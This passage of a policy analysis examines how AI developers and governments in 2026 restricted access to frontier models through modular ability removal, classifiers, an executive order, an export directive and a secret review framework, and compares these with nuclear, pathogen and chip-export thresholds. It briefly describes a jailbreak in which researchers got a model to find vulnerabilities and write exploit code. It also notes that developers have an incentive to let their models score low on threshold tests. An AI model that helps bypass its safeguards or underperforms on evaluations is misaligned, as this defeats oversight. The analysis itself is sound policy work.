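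The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights and restricted their abilities in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private software. The researchers compared GRAM with four other ways of restricting a model. They then trained each restricted model on a small sample of data from the restricted fields to see whether it would regain the ability.

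| Method | How it restricts the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Trains a separate model for each set of permissions, without the withheld texts | Separates the fields well, but training costs five times as much |
| GRAM | Trains once, with a removable module for each field | About as good as filtering |
| Small adapters (FT-LoRA) | Trains on general text, then adds a small set of weights for each field | About as good as filtering, but generally worse with several adapters on at once |
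| Full copies (FT-Full) | Trains on general text, then trains a separate copy for each field | Similar, but the company has to run a separate model for each set of permissions |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | Trains on everything, then tries to remove the withheld field | Further training mostly restored the ability |

GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers labelled only half the training texts. It scored 0.60 in the withheld fields, while filtering and small adapters both scored 0.85 (a lower score means better removal). Filtering cannot remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled, but a GRAM module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb much of what the model learns from such papers. That would be useful because frontier developers train on far more text than anyone could label perfectly.

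The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Withholding a field weakened larger models more in that field, while their general ability and their knowledge of virology, which the researchers had not withheld, held up. These results are encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model with each method at the two largest sizes, and the largest was about three times the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, or whether the method would work on frontier models.

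GRAM also couldn't fully replace classifiers, because a module is either on or off for a user, whatever they ask. An approved virologist would get access to the harmful knowledge as well as the useful knowledge, so the company would still need some way to catch misuse. Users without approval would get weaker answers even to harmless virology questions. Some fields may also overlap too much for any method to separate them.

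### Permission for a field, or for the whole model

For now, anyone who pays can use Fable 5.2 for most tasks, such as writing software or analysing a company's accounts, and needs further permission only for particular fields. A pharmacy works in much the same way, selling toothpaste to anyone but morphine only on prescription.

Restrictions in one field can affect work in another. The developer paddo noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored about five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were not about hacking. People without permission to use the model for security work therefore also lose a little of its ordinary programming ability.

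In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In a separate decision, he delayed training the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, including safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

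Anthropic made the opposite choice in June, when it released Fable 5 with very broad filters because waiting for better ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Under the pause, someone who wants a new model only for spreadsheets has to wait until Anthropic can reliably stop other people using it for hacking or biological weapons. The pause is closer to a licence to release a model than to a licence to use one, except that Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. It covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted organisations first, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. Those organisations would need permission to use the model at all, even for work unrelated to any restricted field.

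## How the US government came to influence who gets a model first

By the summer of 2026, the US government had begun to influence who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI first. In June it set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. It also issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, and asked OpenAI to postpone a public launch.

The government was already testing frontier models under agreements with their developers. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, had arranged with Anthropic and OpenAI to see major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward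 safety* (2026). These agreements let officials examine a model but gave them no say over who else could use it.

By early May the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security, and it also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing partners and the government. The government was itself a customer, and each new partner would compete with it for the same computers, so this second concern had little to do with misuse.

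### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would work in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials.
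2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

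Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model would not be covered just for being able to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Since the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell how close a model is to the threshold, and developers learn their own results only "as appropriate".

The order also required officials to help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a company choosing its own partners is likely to give access to last.

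Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court (section 5(c)), so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue on the basis of the order.

The Congressional Research Service described the order as expanding voluntary oversight "while stopping short of formal licensing". It also warned that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

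Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum on national security uses of AI. It directed agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The government then had separate policies for examining new models and for getting access to them quickly.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government sent it a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern.

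The government used export controls as the legal basis for the directive. It could not have used the framework in the executive order, which did not yet exist. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The firm described it as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

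An export rule can apply to someone in California because US law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. If a company in Boston shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as sending the design to France. The rule exists because people can take what they learn back to their home countries.

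Greenberg Traurig warned that, under the rule, a company could make a deemed export if its foreign staff used a controlled AI model even indirectly. For example, a programmer might use an office tool that automatically sends code to Claude, without ever logging in to Claude. The company would therefore have to trace every program that called the model and find out who could use each one.

Anthropic could not do this for its customers because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address or an internet connection shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. The identity checks in the trusted access programmes covered only a small fraction of users, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including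 US citizens, but kept its older models available.

### Anthropic's objection

The Amazon researchers whose report led to the directive had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. InfoQ (2026) cited reports that Amazon's security team had raised the problem with the White House.

Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

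Later tests supported the claim that this bypass gave attackers little help. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

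Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. The comparison with other models shows that the researchers obtained nothing special with their technique, but it does not show that a more determined attacker would have done as badly. Officials who learned of a bypass three days after launch had some reason to wonder what would come next. That might have justified an urgent investigation, but it was a weak reason for a recall.

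Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. In its view, the directive met none of these standards.

### How the models came back

The White House soon signalled that the restriction could be temporary. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that "Fable goes back into general release", InfoQ reported.

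Anthropic was allowed to restore the less restricted Mythos 5 first. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on Friday 26 June the government sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to provide the model to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the clearance, while the restrictions on the public Fable 5 stayed in place.

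This order makes sense if the main worry is who has the model. Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were, and those users had a clear defensive purpose. Fable's protection depended on its classifiers, which were in doubt. But the decision also meant the government was clearing a model for one group of users while withholding it from another.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique. It also announced four commitments to the government:

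- **Early access.** Government partners would get expanded access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security. They could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- **Warnings.** Anthropic would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it built in response.
- **Staff and computing power.** Dedicated teams would work on the government's research priorities, with a significant amount of computing power for testing.
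- **A common standard.** Anthropic would help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Anthropic said these combined existing work with new proposals, and did not present them as conditions for lifting the controls. It had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years. But it offered early access on the day it regained permission to serve foreign users, a month before the voluntary framework was due.

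Access to Mythos 5 was also only partly restored. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, and it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 got its partial clearance, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were.

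OpenAI wrote of the government, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as possible. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* includes both statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the models more widely that month.

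Anthropic received a legally binding order after its launch, while OpenAI received a request before its own. OpenAI could have refused without breaking any published rule, but it knew that refusing carried a risk because the government had shown two weeks earlier that it could interrupt a launch with a single letter.

The preview also went further than the executive order. The order describes how developers and officials could choose early users, but it gives nobody the power to decide when the public gets access. OpenAI still waited until the administration was satisfied before releasing the model more widely.

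### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it.

On 4 August government staff went over the framework with companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, and companies outside the process would not see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A start-up building its first frontier model might therefore not know what the government expected of it. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that could see the rules. Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they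 carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Under one provision that did become public, the framework does not restrict open models once a developer has released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies can choose to submit closed models, which they run on their own computers, for government review under agreed security terms.

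A practical reason for the difference is that the framework depends on cooperation before release, and a developer can't recall published weights. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that restricting the use of Chinese models was a separate fight. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the choice was also about competition, because the administration seemed to fear a few closed AI companies dominating the market more than it feared Chinese models.

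The list of trusted partners was the most valuable part for other businesses, because a security firm on it could study a new model weeks before its competitors. In August it was unclear who would qualify and whether any foreign government could. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

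The executive order describes what trusted partners are for but not how to become one. Companies applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can read a list of the evidence they need, but no comparable public list existed for the government's programme.

### From September to December

Calls to publish the framework grew. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to release it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December there was still no sign that it had been published.

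On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a separate set of promises to the government by signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies later agreed with the administration's AI task force that each would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027.

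This accord could improve supervision of the developers, but it is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadlines also do not affect which customers get a new model first.

It is less clear how the framework worked for the latest models. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the November launch of both models without mentioning a government review. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month. There is no public account of whether the NSA designated either company's models as covered, how long officials had them or whether officials helped choose the first users.

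A review may still have taken place. The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so a smooth review might leave no public trace. The June and July interventions became visible because they delayed products that customers were expecting. The government also still helps review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system. He accepts that no single step created it, but writes that together the steps let the president decide, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

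The Anthropic directive is central to Conner's case. It affected two models from one company, but he sees it as an implicit threat to every future release. Two weeks later, OpenAI decided to limit GPT-5.6, which fits his explanation. A developer that expects the government to punish a refusal doesn't have a free choice, even if the process is called voluntary.

Conner also worries about favouritism. The Defense Department has been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, and the administration has gone to court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without public criteria, he writes, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that this has happened. He accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that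 another administration might have done the same. But he objects to one president holding this power without safeguards, and he wants Congress to legislate them.

Under the administration's order, the framework is voluntary, so a developer can skip the review without breaking the law. Section 3 authorises no licensing or preclearance. The order does not provide for official approval of a launch; "green light" was Axios's description of the GPT-5.6 decision.

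Conner calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of that disclaimer. Legally, this goes too far, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without contradicting the order. But this also means the disclaimer gives developers very little protection, since the government can still stop a release under another law without creating a licence under the order.

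A second reply is that the restrictions were brief. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and the government let OpenAI proceed 12 days after the limited preview began. A government intent on controlling the industry might have kept the restrictions in place longer. But 19 days is a long time for a frontier model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after the original pair, so the suspension took up nearly a quarter of that period.

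OpenAI may also have cooperated for reasons other than fear of another directive. A source familiar with the framework discussions told Axios that the scheme relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer may want government contracts or help with security. This makes fear a less important explanation, but the two motives are hard to separate when the government is customer, adviser and regulator at once.

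The seven parts of a licensing regime help to show where the comparison works. The framework and the June directive have different gaps.

| Part | Voluntary framework | June export directive |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled thing | No prohibition; developers may submit closed models before release | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals |
| Threshold | A classified level of hacking ability | No published standard; officials acted on one reported jailbreak |
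| Check on applicants | Developers and officials choose trusted partners by unpublished criteria | Nationality, then clearance for more than 100 US institutions |
| Conditions | Mostly unpublished | None published, though Anthropic added a classifier |
| Supervision | Government access before early release | Government tests of the safeguards |
| Withdrawal with appeal | No enforceable rights under the order | Immediate suspension, without detailed reasons |
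| Penalty for acting without permission | None in the order | Penalties under export control law |

The framework lacks the most basic feature of a licence because it does not forbid developers from releasing a model without a review. The directive was a legally binding prohibition, but it was a single order about two models and created no standing procedure through which other developers could apply. Conner's argument depends on combining the framework with the directive, which supplies the penalty the framework lacks.

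That argument is convincing for June and July 2026, when Anthropic needed official clearance to serve its customers and OpenAI behaved as if it needed clearance too. The government mainly controlled the release of models. It chose or approved the first group of users to receive a model, but ordinary customers never had to apply to the government for permission.

The evidence for the months since is much weaker. No second export directive against a frontier model is publicly known, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public without any known interruption. That could mean the government is intervening less, or that developers now settle its objections in private before they announce a launch date. Developers still have no published rule from which to predict what the government might do if they skip the review.

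## What each regime controls and where it draws the line

The US government keeps its threshold for covered frontier models secret, so an AI developer can't look up whether its new model qualifies. The older regimes mostly publish their thresholds. Nuclear inspectors measure material in kilograms, biological regulators list organisms by name, and export officials specify a product's measurable properties. None of these methods is easy to apply to AI.

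### Kilograms and becquerels

The IAEA measures its inspection task in "significant quantities". Under the agency's 2022 definition, one significant quantity is roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

| Material | One significant quantity |
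|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Other uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. The 25 kg counts only the uranium-235, so one significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. The figure allows for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors use it to set how large a diversion they should be able to detect. It isn't a licensing limit, and countries have to account for much smaller amounts.

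The amounts of nuclear material that IAEA inspectors aim to detect may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from NRDC, a US environmental group, that the IAEA should cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235. If NRDC is right, a country could divert enough for a bomb and stay well below the current values.

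The 20% line is partly a convention too. A typical reactor runs on uranium enriched to 3.5–5% and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90% or more, but all highly enriched uranium is potentially usable in a weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. The metal's properties don't change abruptly at 20%, yet the significant quantity drops there from 75 kg of uranium-235 to 25 kg. So a regulator can measure something precisely and still put the line in the wrong place. But the critics and the IAEA agree on the unit of measurement, and the physics they are arguing about will be the same in 50 years.

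Most radioactive sources can't be used to make a nuclear bomb, so US rules grade them by how much radiation they could expose people to. A household smoke detector contains so little radioactive material that its owner needs no licence, but an industrial gauge usually requires one. Extra security rules apply from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Category 2 upwards. For caesium-137, Category 2 begins at 1 trillion becquerels (atomic decays per second) and Category 1 at 100 trillion.

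The rules also cover several small sources kept together. The holder divides the activity of each source by the threshold for its material and adds up the results. Half a trillion becquerels of caesium-137 is 0.5 of the Category 2 threshold, and 0.2 trillion of cobalt-60 is about 0.67 of its 0.3 trillion threshold. The total is about 1.17, which is above 1, so the extra rules apply even though neither source would trigger them alone. Sources weaken on a known schedule, so the holder can work out years ahead when one will drop below the threshold. Cobalt-60, for example, loses half its activity about every five years.

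### Pathogens by name

The Federal Select Agent Program lists living pathogens by name rather than controlling them by weight, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a single vial. Under a 2002 law, the US health secretary decides which agents to list by considering how badly each one harms people, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The agriculture secretary keeps similar lists for diseases of animals and plants. Both secretaries must review their lists at least every two years.

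Toxins cannot reproduce, so the programme does set threshold quantities for them. The head of a research project can hold up to 1 gram of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin.

A more strictly regulated group, Tier 1, contains the agents that someone could most easily misuse to cause mass casualties or devastate the economy. It includes the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents need additional security. Officials have to judge which agents belong in Tier 1, but once they have decided, a laboratory can tell which rules apply to it by identifying the agents it holds.

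A list covers only what officials have thought of. Until 2021, for example, the list did not clearly cover laboratory-made hybrids that combine the virus behind Covid-19 with genes that made the 2003 SARS virus dangerous. The health department added them that year. Regulators also have to exclude weakened strains, such as one used in anthrax vaccines for animals, because an agent's name is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular sample is.

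### Exports by technical parameter

Export officials can't list every product by name either, because manufacturers could get around the list by changing a model number. Much of the US control list instead describes products by what they can do. Rhodium Group's *All In* identifies the two main measures in the list's entry for advanced computing chips, 3A090, as raw computing power and computing power relative to the chip's physical size.

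The first measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under the Commerce Department's October 2023 revision of the entry, any chip that scores 4,800 or more falls in the main category. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), more than three times the threshold.

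The second measure divides that score by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 is also in the main category if the result is at least 5.92. Without this rule, a buyer could get round the first limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

Anyone can use a chip's data sheet to calculate whether it exceeds the limit, so a manufacturer can design a chip to fit just under it. The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it was also fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia found this gap in weeks and sold China the A800, which had the same computing power as its A100 but a slower connection. Although Rhodium Group credits the Commerce Department with unusual agility for a regulator, the department took a year to close the gap by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below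 a 2,400 line in the entry's second category. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

### What an AI threshold could measure

China has gone furthest in writing parameters for AI itself. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export catalogue and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export the rest without a licence but must register the contract (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*).

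According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or has abilities that rank in the world's top ten. Training on what China classes as "important data" would also make a model restricted, and training on "core data" would make it prohibited.

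**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For common designs, it is roughly six times the number of weights the model uses on each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A model that uses 1 trillion weights per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶ operations. The developer has exact records, and an outsider who knows the hardware can make a fair estimate. For example, 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

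Regulators like to measure training compute because they can do so before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the unpublished weights of models above 10²⁶ to its export control list. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would scrap the rule.

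Compute measures the resources used to train a model, and the same amount produces a more capable model every year. A fixed compute threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with far less compute.

The number of weights is an even worse measure, because many large models use only a small part of their weights on each token. Training a model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations if it has 2 trillion weights but uses only 50 billion per token. That is less than a tenth of China's compute limit, but the model would still be restricted because of its size, while one with 1.9 trillion weights and the same training would not be.

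**Benchmark scores** measure what a model can do, which is closer to what regulators care about. China's draft rules apply them to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. According to 荣, the draft restricts an agent technology if it meets all the conditions in any row below.

| Agent technology | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 linked steps | 80% accuracy in dividing the task, 90% success on the steps |
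| Working in groups | At least 60 agents at once | At most twice the time a single agent takes, 85% consistency |
| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, 90% success when combining three or more |

These are much harder to check than the entry for chips, though they look as exact. The result depends on which tasks the testers choose, what tools they give the agent, how long they let it work and how many times it can try. An agent that completes 90% of steps in a shopping task may complete 40% in a laboratory task. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. It would therefore fall below a 50% threshold if testers allowed one attempt and above it if they allowed 30.

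A kilogram of plutonium weighs the same in every laboratory, but an AI score is better understood as a minimum, because it shows only what one group of testers got the model to do with the time and money they had. Someone else may write better software around the model next month and get more out of it without changing its weights. A developer that wants its model to score under the line also has an incentive not to try very hard to draw out the model's abilities, and an inspector would need access to the model and considerable skill to notice.

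China's top-ten test ranks models against each other instead of setting a fixed score. This keeps the line near the frontier as the field advances, but a model can drop off the list without becoming less capable once ten better ones appear. That makes sense for a government protecting a national lead, and the commerce ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Ranking makes much less sense for preventing misuse, because a model can do the same harm after it drops off the list, just as anthrax would still belong on the select agent list if laboratories found ten worse bacteria.

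**The classified cyber threshold** in Executive Order 14409 is a benchmark score that outsiders can't see. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to do well, or badly, on the test questions, and it lets the NSA test for attacks that it would not want to describe in public. But only the government can check the result, and a developer that gets a surprising one can't tell whether its model is dangerous or the test is poor. The Federal Register text directs officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, which sensibly provides for updating the test, but nothing in the order requires them to announce when the threshold changes.

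AI companies themselves mostly control **abilities in a named field**, for example when Anthropic sends a virology question to a weaker model. China's draft would do something similar in law. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, according to Xinhua's 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Like the tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic, the draft controls attack more tightly than defence.

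This is the nearest AI equivalent of the select agent list, and it has the advantage of leaving most uses of a model unrestricted. Deciding what falls inside the field is difficult, however. A laboratory can identify a sample by sequencing its genome, but no such test can determine whether a question about a virus's surface proteins belongs to vaccine research or weapons research. Anthropic redrew its own line for biology within three months of launching Fable 5. Outsiders can discover roughly where a company's line is by sending requests and seeing which ones it blocks, but the company can move the line overnight.

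### Whether using a model is exporting it

However well a government sets its threshold, it must also decide what people may not do with a model that crosses it. The US government's June 2026 directive treated use by a foreigner as an export, even though Anthropic had not shared the weights.

Under China's draft, the commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology passes from inside China to outside, 谢 and 黄 report. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad counts as an export, but letting the customer use it through a website, app or programming interface does not. Running a lightweight version on a device doesn't count either. A Chinese company can get an automatic licence to put the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where it keeps more control.

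荣 puts ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the Chinese company Baidu, above the 2-trillion line. Under the draft, a bank in Singapore could send the model questions over the internet without an export licence. If the bank wanted a copy in its own data centre so that its customers' records never left the building, Baidu would have to apply for a licence. Under the approach that the US took in June, online access alone would count as an export.

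The Chinese rule is far easier to follow, because a company knows where it has installed its models but may not know its users' nationalities. It also protects the business of selling access abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding. But officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne.

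However, a criminal abroad who wants help with an attack needs only the model's answers, which the draft does not control. The US approach controls the right act if the worry is misuse, though nationality is a crude guide to who will misuse a model. The Chinese approach fits a worry about losing the technology itself. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, which would cover a sale like Manus's.

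The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and publishing new open-weight models would qualify for an automatic licence. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects their open versions to escape any real restriction. A company would therefore face more scrutiny for installing an unpublished model at one foreign bank than for releasing the weights to everyone. This too is hard to justify as a safety measure but reasonable as industrial policy, since open models win users for Chinese companies while a private sale may benefit only a foreign rival.

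### Whether AI has a stable threshold

A threshold stays useful only if the same number corresponds to the same danger over time and different people measure it consistently. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2036 as it is now, and two inspectors who weigh it will agree. Training compute can be measured consistently, because a finished training run has a definite total that others can estimate, but 10²⁶ operations will produce a much more capable model in a few years than they do today. Benchmark scores meet neither condition unless everyone uses the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, and even then an old score can understate what a model can do with better tools.

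AI therefore has no stable threshold at present. Older regimes also draw imperfect lines, but officials have more time to revise them. They can leave two years between reviews of the select agent list because new pathogens rarely appear. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, and at that pace it would release eight or nine models between reviews.

A workable substitute would be to fix the testing procedure and let the number change. The regulator could use compute to decide which models it must examine, since compute is easy to check and available early. It could test each of those models under published rules on tools, spending and attempts, and retest older models as the tools improve. The questions could stay secret, as the NSA's do. Developers still wouldn't know in advance exactly how a new model would score, but they could repeat the procedure on their own questions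 and get a fair idea before setting a launch date.

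## How applicants are checked

Once officials have decided what to control, they have to decide who may have it. They can check who an applicant is, what is on their record, why they want the item, whether they can handle it safely and where they will keep it. Identity and criminal records are easy to check in databases, but the other checks usually require someone's judgement and sometimes a visit.

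### A licence for radioactive material

A company that wants an industrial gauge containing caesium-137 usually has to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its state's regulator. The company names the material, its purpose and the most it will hold at one time. It also describes its premises, its safety and waste plans, and the training of the person in charge of radiation safety. The NRC's form, *Application for Materials License*, takes an estimated 4.3 hours to complete, and wilfully lying on it is a crime.

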